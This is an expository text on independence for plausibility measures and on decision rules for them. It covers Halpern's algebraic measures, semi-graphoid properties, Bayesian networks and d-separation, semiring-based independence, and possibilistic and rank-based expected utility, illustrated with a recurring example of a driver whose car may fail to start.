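Halpern designed algebraic measures with Bayesian networks in mind. In these networks, a missing arrow represents some kind of independence. They work for ranks, product-based possibilities and lists of probabilities much as they do for ordinary probability. They also work for min-based possibilities, but are of little use because so few events are independent under that measure.

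### Why independence has to hold in both directions

In probability theory, U and V are independent if learning V does not change the probability of U. When U and V have positive probability, P(U|V) = P(U), P(V|U) = P(V) and P(U and V) = P(U) × P(V) are equivalent, so we only need to check one of them.

Min-based possibility breaks this link. Suppose a driver assigns these possibilities:

| | Lights left on | Lights off |
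|---|---|---|
| Battery flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Battery sound | 0.7 | 1 |

Irrelevance is not symmetric in this example. A flat battery has possibility 0.5, and learning that the lights were on all night leaves it at 0.5. "Lights left on" has possibility 0.7, but learning that the battery is flat raises it to 1, because "flat and left on" has the same possibility as "flat".

Halpern therefore requires both directions. U and V are independent given Z if

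- Pl(U|V and Z) = Pl(U|Z), provided that "V and Z" is a permissible condition, and
- Pl(V|U and Z) = Pl(V|Z), provided that "U and Z" is a permissible condition.

This requirement is very demanding under min-based conditioning. Suppose U and V are independent, and U is possible but no more possible than V. By Alg2, the possibility of "U and V" is the smaller of the two possibilities, which is that of U. Conditioning on U then gives V possibility 1, so by independence V must also have possibility 1 unconditionally. A driver who gives a flat battery possibility 0.5 and an empty tank 0.2 therefore cannot treat them as independent, even if she thinks they are unrelated.

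In probability, if U is independent of V, so is the complement of U. This can also fail for other plausibility measures. Suppose a driver using ranks gives rank 0 to "new battery and starts" and "old battery and starts", rank 1 to "old battery and fails", and rank 2 to "new battery and fails". "The car starts" is independent of "the battery is new", since each has rank 0 before and after she learns the other. "The car fails" is not independent of "the battery is new", because its rank goes from 1 to 2 when she learns that the battery is new. Peter Walley's definition of independence requires it to hold for complements too, but Halpern's does not.

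The difference disappears for variables, which are the nodes of a Bayesian network. A variable, such as the state of the battery, takes one of several values. Two variables are independent if every value of one is independent of every value of the other. So the battery's age and the car's behaviour are not independent variables in this example.

### Four laws of independence

Let X, Y, Y′ and Z be sets of variables with no members in common. The semi-graphoid properties are these:

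- Symmetry. If X is independent of Y given Z, then Y is independent of X given Z.
- Decomposition. If X is independent of Y and Y′ together given Z, then X is independent of Y given Z.
- Weak union. If X is independent of Y and Y′ together given Z, then X is independent of Y given Y′ and Z.
- Contraction. If X is independent of Y given Z, and of Y′ given Y and Z, then X is independent of Y and Y′ together given Z.

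Spohn's *On the Properties of Conditional Independence* compares strictly positive probability measures with ranking functions on laws of this kind, which he considers crucial to the theory of causation. Halpern's Theorem 4.5 states that every algebraic measure has all four properties. To keep the formulas short, I write x for "X has the value x", do the same for the other variables, and omit Z, which would appear in every condition.

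Symmetry is part of the definition. Decomposition has two halves:

1. Learning x does not change the plausibility of y. By assumption, Pl(y and y′|x) = Pl(y and y′) for every value y′. Adding these up over all values of Y′ gives Pl(y|x) = Pl(y), by Alg1.
2. Learning y does not change the plausibility of x. By assumption, Pl(x|y and y′) = Pl(x) whenever "y and y′" is a permissible condition, so x is equally plausible in every case. As we saw with reasoning by cases, Alg1 to Alg3 then give Pl(x|y) = Pl(x).

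Contraction needs only Alg2. Learning y and then y′ leaves x where it was, by the two assumptions in turn. In the other direction,

Pl(y and y′|x) = Pl(y′|x and y) ⊗ Pl(y|x) = Pl(y′|y) ⊗ Pl(y) = Pl(y and y′).

(If Pl(y|x) is ⊥, so are both ends of the equation.)

Weak union is where cancellation comes in. Factoring both sides of Pl(y and y′|x) = Pl(y and y′) gives

Pl(y|x and y′) ⊗ Pl(y′|x) = Pl(y|y′) ⊗ Pl(y′).

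By decomposition, Pl(y′|x) = Pl(y′), so if this factor is not ⊥, Alg4 lets us cancel it to get Pl(y|x and y′) = Pl(y|y′). The other direction also follows from decomposition, since Pl(x|y and y′) and Pl(x|y′) both equal Pl(x).

Halpern cites Acc4 to show that the factor is not ⊥, as the proviso requires, but Acc4 only guarantees that plausible events are permissible conditions, not the converse. The proof works in standard spaces, where every permissible condition is plausible. In other spaces, weak union can fail.

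Suppose a driver gives probability 0 to a flat battery and to a broken alternator, but can still condition on either or both. If she learns that one has failed, she remains certain that the other works. She gives frost probability 0.9 if both have failed and 0.5 otherwise. The battery is then independent of the frost and the alternator together. But once she knows that the alternator is broken, learning that the battery is also flat raises the probability of frost from 0.5 to 0.9. Her measure satisfies Alg1 to Alg4, so the theorem needs the extra assumption that the space is standard. With that assumption, the theorem still covers ranks, both kinds of possibility, lists of probabilities and ordinary probability with conditioning by division.

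### Can we define independence by multiplication?

Textbooks often define independence by the formula P(U and V) = P(U) × P(V). Lotfi Zadeh used its counterpart for possibilities and called it noninteraction. In Halpern's general version, U and V do not interact given Z if

Pl(U and V|Z) = Pl(U|Z) ⊗ Pl(V|Z).

Independence implies noninteraction, because it lets us replace Pl(U|V and Z) with Pl(U|Z) in Alg2. The converse fails in the example of the driver's lights. "Flat and left on" has possibility 0.5, which equals min(0.5, 0.7), so the two events do not interact, but they are not independent because one is relevant to the other.

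To get from noninteraction back to independence, we compare the formula with Alg2:

Pl(U|V and Z) ⊗ Pl(V|Z) = Pl(U|Z) ⊗ Pl(V|Z).

Cancelling Pl(V|Z) would finish the proof, but Alg4 allows this only for meaningful combinations, and the pair on the right may not be one. In the lights example, with U as "left on" and V as "flat", that pair is (0.7, 0.5), which never arises from min-based conditioning. Halpern therefore assumes cancellation for all pairs of values. He also assumes a standard space, so that the cancelled factor is not ⊥. Ordinary probability, ranks and product-based possibility meet both conditions, so the two notions coincide for all three.

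The space must be standard because otherwise an event can fail to interact with itself without being independent of itself. For example, let b be the event that a driver's new battery is flat, and suppose she is certain that it isn't. Then P(b) = 0 = P(b) × P(b), so b does not interact with itself, but b is not independent of itself, since P(b|b) = 1.

### A coin with two heads or two tails

With lists of probabilities, noninteraction means independence under every measure in the set, which Luis de Campos and Serafín Moral call type-1 independence. They consider two tosses of a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Heads has the list (1, 0) on each toss, and so does "heads both times". Since (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) = (1, 0), the tosses do not interact, even though the result of the first determines the result of the second.

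Halpern's definition gives the better answer here. Given heads on the first toss, heads on the second has the value (1, \*), because the measure for the two-tailed coin has no probabilities conditional on heads. This value counts as ⊤ and differs from (1, 0), so the tosses are not independent.

In general, leaving aside events that are certain or impossible under every measure, two events are independent in his sense if they are independent under each measure and no measure gives either of them probability 0. (His own summary asks only that the same measures give both events probability 0, but heads on the first toss and heads on the second pass that test.)

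Walley pointed out that this success depends on the zeros. Suppose instead that the coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.99 or 0.01. Heads on the second toss has the list (0.99, 0.01), and conditioning on heads on the first toss leaves the list unchanged, so both definitions now count the tosses as independent. But someone who thought the two chances equally likely would raise the probability of heads on the second toss from 0.5 to about 0.98 after seeing the first toss land heads.

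Neither definition captures this kind of learning, because conditioning never shifts weight from one measure to another, as we saw with the two mechanics. Halpern concedes this but defends his definition by arguing that it belongs to an algebraic measure and so supports networks. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because type-1 independence also has the four semi-graphoid properties, since each measure in the set has them separately.

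### How a Bayesian network works

*The Bayesian Network Representation*, a textbook chapter, traces the compactness of these networks to two ideas: representing which variables are independent, and choosing numbers that take advantage of it. Suppose a driver considers five variables, each with two values: whether she left the lights on, whether the tank is empty, whether the battery is flat, whether the radio is dead and whether the car fails to start. She draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects:

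- from the lights to the battery
- from the battery to the radio
- from the battery and the tank to the car

The arrows must never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are those we can reach by following arrows from it. A network is compatible with a measure if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For example, once she knows the state of the battery, the radio should not depend on the lights or on whether the car starts.

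Five variables with two values each make 32 worlds, so specifying an arbitrary probability measure takes 31 numbers. With the network, she needs only ten: one each for the lights and the tank, two each for the battery and the radio, and four for the car. She can then find the probability of any world by multiplying five conditional probabilities, one for each variable.

Halpern's Theorem 5.2 shows that we can build such a network for any algebraic measure, again assuming the space is standard. We list the variables in some order. For each one, we find a smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones, then draw an arrow to it from each variable in that set.

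This directly guarantees independence only from earlier variables. If the order is lights, tank, battery, radio, car, the construction makes the radio independent of the lights and the tank given the battery. Compatibility also requires independence from the car, which comes later. The semi-graphoid properties close the gap:

1. By construction, the car is independent of the lights and the radio given the battery and the tank.
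2. By weak union, the car is independent of the radio given the lights, the battery and the tank. By symmetry, the radio is independent of the car given the same three.
3. The radio is also independent of the lights and the tank given the battery. Contraction combines the two facts, so the radio is independent of the lights, the tank and the car given the battery.

Thomas Verma proved the general result for probability using only the four properties, so his proof applies without change. The order does affect how useful the network is. If we started with the car, for instance, we would need an arrow between the battery and the tank, because the two become relevant to each other once we know the car has failed.

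### From tables to a measure

Now suppose the driver starts with a network and fills in its tables using ranks:

| Event | Rank |
|---|---|
| Lights left on | 1 |
| Tank empty | 2 |
| Battery flat | 0 if the lights were left on, otherwise 2 |
| Radio dead | 0 if the battery is flat, otherwise 3 |
| Car fails | 0 if the battery is flat or the tank is empty, otherwise 3 |

The opposite value has rank 0 where the table has a positive rank, and we set it to 1 where the table has 0. The rank of a world is the sum of its five entries. If she left the lights on, the battery is flat, the tank is full, the radio is dead and the car fails, the rank is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1.

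Do tables like these always determine exactly one measure? For probability the answer is an easy yes. For other values, Halpern was surprised by how many assumptions he needed. He calls a set of values, with its ⊕ and ⊗, BN-compatible if it satisfies eight conditions, which fall into five groups:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Rearranging | BN1: both operations are commutative and associative. BN3: ⊗ distributes over ⊕ from either side. |
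| Zero and one | BN2: ⊥ and ⊤ behave like 0 and 1. |
| Dividing | BN4: cancellation holds. BN5: if a sum is at most d, we can divide the sum and each of its terms by d, and the quotients still add up. |
| Meaningful sums | BN6: reordering the terms of a meaningful sum, or dropping the last ones, leaves a meaningful sum. BN7: multiplying out two meaningful sums gives another, if the products are meaningful. |
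| Order | BN8: further terms never make a sum smaller. |

BN3 and BN4, like Alg3 and Alg4, apply only to meaningful combinations. But there is no measure yet to determine which combinations are meaningful, so they have to be specified along with the set of values.

The proof of Theorem 5.6 builds the measure in stages. Multiplying table entries gives the plausibility of each world, and adding these gives the plausibility of each event. For conditional plausibilities, BN5 ensures that a quotient exists, and BN4 ensures that there is only one. The last step shows that this measure has the network's independencies. It requires regrouping factors that come in different orders for different events, so ⊗ must be commutative, which Alg1 to Alg4 did not require.

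The tables themselves must meet two conditions. The entries for a variable must add up to ⊤ for each combination of its parents' values, and the products that the proof uses must be meaningful. For probabilities every product is meaningful, but min-based possibility rules out many tables. The battery and the tank have no arrow between them in the driver's network, so it would have to make them independent. Possibilities of 0.5 for a flat battery and 0.2 for an empty tank are therefore inadmissible. (The pairs in Halpern's printed condition put the parent's entry before the child's, which is the wrong way round for the minimum.)

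### Reading independence off the arrows

A network contains more independencies than the ones in its definition. The criterion for finding them is d-separation. A trail is a route through the network that follows arrows in either direction. A set Z of variables blocks a trail at a variable in the middle of it in either of these situations:

- The variable is in Z, and the trail's two arrows do not both point into it.
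- Both arrows point into the variable, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every trail between them. Knowing the state of the battery blocks the trail from the radio to the car. Two arrows meet at the car on the trail from the battery to the tank, so that trail is blocked until we learn that the car has failed.

An empty tank starts at rank 2, and learning that the battery is flat would not change that. A failure has rank 1, and an empty tank together with a failure has rank 2, so after a failure the rank of an empty tank drops to 2 − 1 = 1. If the driver then finds that the battery is flat, the tank's rank returns to 2, because the battery explains the failure and removes the reason to suspect the tank.

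Geiger, Verma and Pearl proved that if Z d-separates X from Y, then the independence of X and Y given Z follows from the network's defining independencies by the four semi-graphoid properties (Theorem 5.7 in Halpern's paper). This independence therefore holds for every standard algebraic measure compatible with the network.

Theorem 5.10 gives the converse. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, some compatible measure makes X and Y dependent given Z, provided that the set of values is rich. The set is rich if it contains values d and d′ such that d ⊕ d′ = ⊤ and all their products, up to a certain length, are meaningful. Neither value should be ⊥, although Halpern's definition omits this condition. Without it, ⊥ and ⊤ would always qualify, and the variables in his construction would be constant. Both values can be 1/2 for probability and 0 for ranks.

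The construction keeps one open trail between X and Y, plus paths to variables in Z from the points where the trail's arrows meet. Variables without parents get the values d and d′. A variable with one parent copies it, and a variable with two parents records whether they differ. Suppose the car fails exactly when either the battery or the tank is at fault, but not both. If we know that the car has failed, learning whether the battery is at fault tells us whether the tank is.

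For sets of probabilities, the answer depends on how independence is defined. In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman studies epistemic independence, where learning about one variable leaves the bounds for the other unchanged. Some desirable separation properties fail under the usual compatibility condition, so he proposes a stronger one that restores them.

Halpern describes Alg1 to Alg4 as sufficient for representing a measure by a network, but possibly not necessary.

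### Local computation without conditioning

Networks also reduce the number of calculations. The driver's car fails in 16 of the 32 worlds. Finding the probability of a failure by multiplying out each of these worlds and adding the results takes 64 multiplications and 15 additions. If we instead calculate the probability of a flat battery from the entries for the lights, and then combine it with the entries for the tank and the car, we need only 12 multiplications and 5 additions. We can ignore the radio because its entries add up to 1.

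The shortcut works because distributivity lets us add up the cases for one variable before multiplying by factors that do not involve it. Shenoy and Shafer (1988), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-Function Propagation*, asked what such local computation needs in general. Their basic objects are valuations, which are pieces of information about groups of variables, such as the tables in a network. One operation combines two valuations and another, marginalization, removes variables from a valuation. They require three things:

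- The order and grouping of combinations make no difference.
- The order in which we remove variables makes no difference.
- If a variable occurs in only one of two valuations, we can remove it from that one before combining them.

These axioms do not mention conditional plausibility. Shafer and Shenoy (1990), in *Probability Propagation*, point out that the divisions behind conditional probabilities are unnecessary if we want only the probabilities of individual variables or groups of them. Their method therefore covers belief functions, which Alg1 excludes. A valuation can hold a belief function's entire distribution of masses. Combining two such valuations multiplies their masses and intersects the sets they are assigned to, so the method never has to compute a result from the values of single events alone.

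Some well-known algorithms use division. *Local computation with valuations from a commutative semigroup (1997)* investigates which further assumptions these algorithms need and shows that belief functions can meet them.

Shenoy later defined conditional independence for valuations as well. X and Y are independent given Z if the joint valuation is a combination of one valuation on X and Z and another on Y and Z. This definition applies to probabilities, ranks, possibilities and belief functions, and has the semi-graphoid properties. So a measure can support independence and efficient calculation without being algebraic in Halpern's sense. It may, however, lack a conditional plausibility for each pair of events, which Halpern's approach starts from. In *Graphical Models for Belief Functions*, Shenoy (2025) lists optimisation, systems of equations and relational databases among the other applications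 of the framework.

### Independence in tables of any kind

Hannula (2023), in *Conditional independence on semiring relations*, starts from tables instead of events. Each row of a table combines values of several variables and carries an element of a semiring, a set with a sum and a product that are defined for all pairs and obey the usual laws, except that there need be no subtraction or division. Writing R(x, z) for the sum over all rows that contain x and z, he calls X and Y independent given Z if

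R(x, z) ⊗ R(y, z) = R(x, y, z) ⊗ R(z) for all values x, y and z.

One of his examples is a list of hotel prices. A double room costs 100 for one person and 120 for two on one date, and 120 and 140 on another. If the minimum serves as the sum and addition as the product, as with ranks, the date and the number of people are independent given the type of room. For two people on the more expensive date, the equation is 120 + 120 = 140 + 100, which holds because a second person adds 20 on either date.

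Symmetry and decomposition hold in every semiring. Hannula proves weak union and contraction for semirings that allow cancellation and are positive, meaning that non-zero elements never add up or multiply to zero. Possibility theorists routinely use a positive semiring without cancellation, the numbers from 0 to 1 with maximum as addition and minimum as multiplication, though Hannula calls such semirings "somewhat artificial".

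Cancellation turns out not to be necessary there. In this semiring, the equation reduces to Poss(x, y, z) = min(Poss(x, z), Poss(y, z)). Suppose X is independent of Y and Y′ together, with no Z. By decomposition, Poss(x, y′) = min(Poss(x), Poss(y′)), so

min(Poss(x, y′), Poss(y, y′)) = min(Poss(x), Poss(y′), Poss(y, y′)) = min(Poss(x), Poss(y, y′)) = Poss(x, y, y′).

The middle step drops Poss(y′) because it is never smaller than Poss(y, y′). The result is weak union, and a similar calculation gives contraction. A driver who uses the minimum can therefore draw useful networks if she accepts this weaker form of independence. A flat battery with possibility 0.5 and an empty tank with possibility 0.2 then need no arrow between them. But learning that the tank is empty still raises the min-based possibility of a flat battery to 1.

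Milan Studený found a law of independence that holds for all probability measures but does not follow from the four properties, and later proved that no finite list of laws is complete. His law fails for ordinary database tables, which record only whether a row is present. Hannula shows that any law valid in a semiring with an idempotent sum also holds for database tables, so Studený's law fails for ranks and possibilities too. Some independencies therefore follow from others under probability but not under ranks or possibilities. This difference does not affect d-separation, because the four properties are enough to derive every independence that follows from the ones that define a network.

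### Cutting wires instead of tracing trails

*The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) replaces the arrows with a diagram of wires and boxes. Each wire carries a variable, and each box is a mechanism that produces its output from its inputs. To test whether two sets of variables X and Y are independent given a third set Z, we discard all other variables, along with any box whose outputs have all been discarded. We then cut the wires for Z. If this disconnects X from Y, the diagram implies that they are independent given Z.

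This removes the need for a special rule where two arrows meet. If the driver ignores whether the car starts, the box for starting disappears, and nothing connects the battery to the tank. If she observes whether it starts, the box has to stay, and cutting its output wire leaves the battery and the tank connected through their inputs to the box.

Fritz and Klingler prove that a distribution fits a diagram exactly when it has all the independencies the test finds. They mainly assume that conditionals exist, which lets us generate several outputs one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. Halpern's theorems cover variables with finitely many values, while theirs also cover continuous variables, such as a battery's voltage, and mechanisms that have several outputs or appear more than once. They also apply their result to possibility, but only in a form where outcomes are either possible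 or impossible, with no degrees in between.

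## Can such plausibilities guide decisions?

We can use probabilities to choose between acts by calculating each act's expected utility. We multiply the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and add the results. With another kind of plausibility, we can try to replace both the multiplication and the addition. For ranks and possibilities, this gives a workable rule if each utility is a pair of values instead of a single number, but the best act under this rule is sometimes not the one with the highest expected utility.

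### The car or the motorbike

Suppose a driver has a job interview and can take her car or borrow a motorbike. The car fails only if the battery is flat, which has probability 0.1. The motorbike can fail in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with probability 0.01. If her vehicle fails, she misses the interview. With utility 1 for attending and 0 for missing it, the expected utilities are

car: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and motorbike: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

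She should take the car.

Now let 0.1 and 0.01 be degrees of possibility, with possibility 1 for each vehicle working. If we replace addition with the maximum, the car gets max(1 ⊗ 1, 0.1 ⊗ 0) = 1, whether ⊗ is multiplication or the minimum, and the motorbike also gets 1. The risk of failure doesn't affect either value, because success is fully possible with both vehicles. Probability avoids this problem because the probability of success determines the probability of failure.

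When the product is the minimum, this formula is called optimistic utility. Its pessimistic counterpart is the smallest value of max(1 − Poss(x), u(x)) over all outcomes x, so a bad outcome counts for less if it is less possible. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) describes this pessimistic utility as a weighted version of Wald's criterion, which ranks acts by their worst outcomes. Under pessimistic utility, the car gets 0.9 and the motorbike 0.99.

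Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, argue that both formulas leave out too much. Once the worst outcome is fully possible, no other outcome affects the result of the pessimistic formula. A sure loss of $1,000 then counts as no worse than a gamble in which losing $1,000 and winning $1,000,000 are both fully possible. The optimistic formula has the opposite flaw, since it ranks that gamble no lower than a sure gain of $1,000,000.

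### Utilities as pairs

Giang and Shenoy start from the usual way of measuring an outcome's utility, which is to find an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If arriving late is as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and a 0.1 chance of missing the interview, its utility is 0.9. With possibilities, we need both numbers, so the utility of an outcome is a pair ⟨λ, μ⟩, where λ is the possibility of the best outcome in the equivalent gamble and μ is that of the worst. The best outcome has utility ⟨1, 0⟩ and the worst has ⟨0, 1⟩. A pair is better if λ is higher or μ is lower. Any two pairs are comparable because one entry in each pair is always 1.

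The utility of an act is the maximum of Poss(x) ⊗ u(x) over its outcomes, calculated separately for each of the two entries. In effect, we replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble, then reason by cases to find how possible it is to end up with the best outcome and how possible it is to end up with the worst.

The car has utility ⟨1, 0.1⟩ and the motorbike has ⟨1, 0.01⟩, so the driver should take the motorbike. Expected utility favours the car instead, because taking the maximum makes twenty faults no more possible than one. If the figures are frequencies, the advice is bad, since she would miss twice as many interviews by motorbike. It is reasonable only if a flat battery is more plausible than any number of these faults together. On Weydert's scale of ranks and real numbers, she could give the battery (1, 1) and each fault (1, 0.1). The twenty faults would then add up to (1, 2), and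 the car would be the better choice.

The two products for possibility give different answers when there is an outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose a later bus would get the driver to the interview late, and being late has utility ⟨1, 0.1⟩. She can try the car first and fall back on the bus, or take the bus from the start.

| | Probability | Product-based | Min-based |
|---|---|---|---|
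| Try the car first | 0.99 | ⟨1, 0.01⟩ | ⟨1, 0.1⟩ |
| Take the bus | 0.9 | ⟨1, 0.1⟩ | ⟨1, 0.1⟩ |

Trying the car first is never worse than taking the bus and is better whenever the car starts, but min-based possibility ranks them equally. A flat battery has possibility 0.1, and min(0.1, ⟨1, 0.1⟩) = ⟨0.1, 0.1⟩, so the small risk of being late counts as heavily against the car as certain lateness counts against the bus.

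*Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012) describes a rule that compares pessimistic utilities first and uses optimistic ones to break ties. If being late has utility 0.9 on both scales, both acts have a pessimistic utility of 0.9, but trying the car has an optimistic utility of 1 against 0.9 for the other act. The rule doesn't help with the motorbike, whose pessimistic utility is already higher.

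Multiplication also produces ties. Suppose arriving five minutes late has utility ⟨1, 0.01⟩ and arriving half an hour late has utility ⟨1, 0.1⟩. A tram that normally arrives five minutes late, but arrives half an hour late with possibility 0.1, has utility ⟨1, 0.01⟩, the same as one that is certain to arrive five minutes late.

In *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013), Giang and Shenoy accept such ties as a drawback of a coarse scale. The paper's theory uses ranks, and they show that its formula gives the order of magnitude of ordinary expected utility. In one example, a homeowner must decide how strong an earthquake her house should withstand, on a scale from 0 to 12. She gives intensity 4 rank 0 and intensity 12 rank 7. The calculation places her prospect between facing an earthquake of intensity 3 for sure and facing one of intensity 4 for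 sure, so she should build for intensity 4. A rule that considers only the worst case would have her build for intensity 12.

### Deriving the formula from preferences

Paul Weng extends the pairs to other scales in *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility*. His scales have a sum and a product that are defined everywhere and obey the usual laws, including distributivity. A utility is a pair ⟨λ, μ⟩ with λ ⊕ μ = ⊤, and the algebraic expected utility of an act a is

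AEU(a) = ⊕ₓ Pl(a yields x) ⊗ u(x), where x runs over the outcomes.

Weng derives this formula from axioms about preferences between gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for ordinary expected utility. He assumes that people judge a gamble whose prizes are further gambles only by the plausibilities of the final outcomes, which they calculate with ⊕ and ⊗. One of his two theorems uses these axioms:

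- Order. Preferences are transitive, but some gambles may be incomparable.
- Non-triviality. Two gambles between the best and worst outcomes are equally good only if they give those outcomes the same plausibilities.
- Independence. Replacing a prize in a gamble with one that is at least as good never makes the gamble worse.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

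The theorem also needs two solvability conditions on the scale:

- Shifting. If ⟨λ, μ⟩ is at least as good as ⟨λ′, μ′⟩, a single value ν satisfies both λ = λ′ ⊕ ν and μ′ = μ ⊕ ν.
- Splitting. For any λ and μ, some pair ⟨ρ, σ⟩ with ρ ⊕ σ = ⊤ satisfies (λ ⊕ μ) ⊗ ρ = λ and (λ ⊕ μ) ⊗ σ = μ.

For probabilities, moving from ⟨0.8, 0.2⟩ to ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩ is a shift of 0.1, and splitting means rescaling two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Given both conditions, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its algebraic expected utility is at least as high.

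Weng states without proof that Weydert's quasi-measures meet all the conditions. Splitting follows from Weydert's postulates, which let us divide λ and μ by their sum. If the sum is not ⊥, distributivity and cancellation make the quotients add up to ⊤. Shifting holds for Weydert's pairs of a rank and a real number, as one can check case by case.

Weng's other application is to lexicographic probabilities, which are lists of probability measures in order of priority. A person compares acts by expected utility under the first measure and uses later measures only to break ties. Suppose the driver's first measure gives probability 1 to her new battery being fine, and her second gives probability 1 to it being flat. Carrying jump leads is no trouble and would let her start the car if the battery were flat. Her expected utilities under the two measures are (1, 1) with the leads and (1, 0) without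 them, so she should take them, though the first measure alone would leave her indifferent.

This rule fits Weng's formula if we add and multiply the lists entry by entry. But shifting then fails, so his theorem with the solvability conditions does not cover these lists. For example, ⟨(0.5, 0.2), (0.5, 0.8)⟩ is better than ⟨(0.4, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7)⟩, but the shift would have to be (0.1, −0.1), and lists of probabilities have no negative entries. Infinitesimal probabilities avoid this problem because 0.1 − 0.1ε is positive.

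### Decisions without numbers

The solvability conditions can also fail for Darwiche and Ginsberg's degrees of support. Phan Giang and Sathyakama Sandilya had already proposed a decision theory for these degrees in *Decision Making for Symbolic Probability*. They equate every act with a simple one that yields the best prize if an event G occurs, the worst prize if L occurs, and a neutral prize otherwise. The act's utility is the pair ⟨Φ(G), Φ(L)⟩, the supports for gain and loss. An act is at least as good as another if it has at least as much support for gain and no more support for loss.

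Both supports are needed because the support for an event does not determine the support for its complement. Someone who knows nothing about a bet may assign support ⊤ to both winning and losing, while someone who is sure to win assigns ⊤ to winning and ⊥ to losing, so only the second entry of the pair distinguishes them. With probabilities and no neutral prize, the pair is ⟨x, 1 − x⟩, and the formula reduces to expected utility.

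Giang and Sandilya do not require a person to rank every pair of acts. They see no reason to prefer a bet on one event to a bet on another if the supports for the two events are incomparable. Requiring a preference would also make it impossible to infer someone's beliefs from their bets.

Giang and Sandilya apply the theory to Ellsberg's urn, where people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "not red" to "not blue". They give each of the eight events its own support and infer the order of the supports from the preferences. Darwiche and Ginsberg's order requires some value that, when added to the support for blue, gives the support for red. The urn provides no such value, so Giang and Sandilya add a die. For instance, a bet on "blue, or the die shows 1" might be exactly as good as a bet on red.

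This works only because the sum satisfies so few conditions. Red has more support than blue, but "red or yellow" has less than "blue or yellow". A sum that respects the order cannot produce this pattern, as Friedman and Halpern's condition DECOMP shows. Full associativity would also rule it out. If b ⊕ c = r, adding y to both sides and regrouping gives (b ⊕ y) ⊕ c = r ⊕ y, so "red or yellow" would have at least as much support as "blue or yellow". Ranks, possibilities and ordinary probabilities therefore cannot reproduce Ellsberg's pattern in this way.

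A set of probability measures can reproduce this pattern if we rank acts by their lowest expected utility. With a prize of utility 1, that value is 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Giang and Sandilya object that this rule also makes a bet on "red or blue" no better than a bet on red alone. They also dislike separating choice from belief, since the rule ranks the bet on red above the bet on blue although the plausibilities of red and blue are incomparable.

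### A formula that fits any preference

In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern's generalised expected utility has the same form as Weng's, but its plausibilities, utilities and expected utilities may belong to three different sets. The product combines a plausibility with a utility, and the sum combines the results. The sum must be commutative and associative, ⊤ ⊗ u must equal u, and utilities must keep their order when they appear as expected utilities. Chu and Halpern do not require distributivity or transitive preferences.

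Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts fits this formula, where an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Their proof uses each event as its own plausibility and each outcome as its own utility. The product pairs an event with an outcome, and the sum collects the pairs. The "expected utility" of trying the car first is then the list "battery sound: on time; battery flat: late", which only describes the act. They order these lists by the person's preferences, so even someone who prefers the car to the motorbike, the motorbike to the bus and the bus to the car maximises generalised expected utility. Requiring the sum to preserve order does not exclude any preferences either.

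A decision rule is harder to represent than a single set of preferences, because the formula has to work for all the beliefs and tastes to which the rule applies. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, prove that it can do this, without changing those beliefs and tastes, exactly when the rule meets two conditions:

- It ranks acts with a constant utility by that utility.
- It treats two acts alike if they give every utility the same plausibility.

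Minimax regret, which minimises how far an act could fall short of the best available one, meets both conditions. But in the rule's representation, an event's "plausibility" depends on the highest utility any available act could achieve if that event occurs, so it does not measure belief.

Choquet expected utility, a rule for belief functions, fails the second condition. Suppose the evidence shows only that the true state is s₁ or s₂, and not s₃. One act has utilities 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, and another has 3, 2 and 1. Each utility has belief 0 under both acts, because each single state has belief 0. But the rule assigns 1 to the first act and 2 to the second, the lowest expected utility each can have under a probability measure consistent with the evidence. If the representation only has to preserve the order of beliefs and tastes, almost every rule fits, including Choquet expected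 utility.

So the general formula does not constrain choice. Chu and Halpern call this "a feature, not a bug", since they wanted a framework for comparing rules, not another rule. Constraints come from what we require of the operations and the order. Chu and Halpern show that each of Savage's first six postulates for rational preference corresponds to such a requirement. Under one postulate, the choice between two acts should depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. For the sum, this means adding the same term to two values must never change how they compare.

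The maximum does not meet this requirement. Suppose a bridge is closed with possibility 0.1, and the closure would make the driver miss her interview with either vehicle. The car's utility is still ⟨1, 0.1⟩, but the motorbike's falls from ⟨1, 0.01⟩ to ⟨1, 0.1⟩, so she no longer has reason to prefer it. Under probability, if the closure has probability 0.1 and is independent of the vehicles' faults, the car's expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the motorbike's from 0.8 to 0.72, so she would still prefer the car. Weng's independence axiom allows a strict preference to become a tie in this way, but never the opposite preference. His axioms therefore rule out the cycle between the car, the motorbike and the bus, but they let the driver use either the sum that favours the car or the one that favours the motorbike.

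## What follows for belief, default rules and conditionals?

With ranks, a person who believes two things can always believe both together, and reasoning with rules such as "birds typically fly" obeys simple laws. Both advantages come from taking the sum of two ranks to be the smaller one, which also lets her ignore any finite number of small doubts.

### Belief and the lottery

In ranking theory, a person believes an event A if she disbelieves its negation, which means that κ(not A) > 0. If she believes A and believes B, she also believes "A and B". The negation of "A and B" is the union of "not A" and "not B", and its rank is the smaller of their two ranks, which are both positive. The same holds for possibility measures if belief in A means that Poss(not A) is less than 1, because the larger of two numbers below 1 is still below 1.

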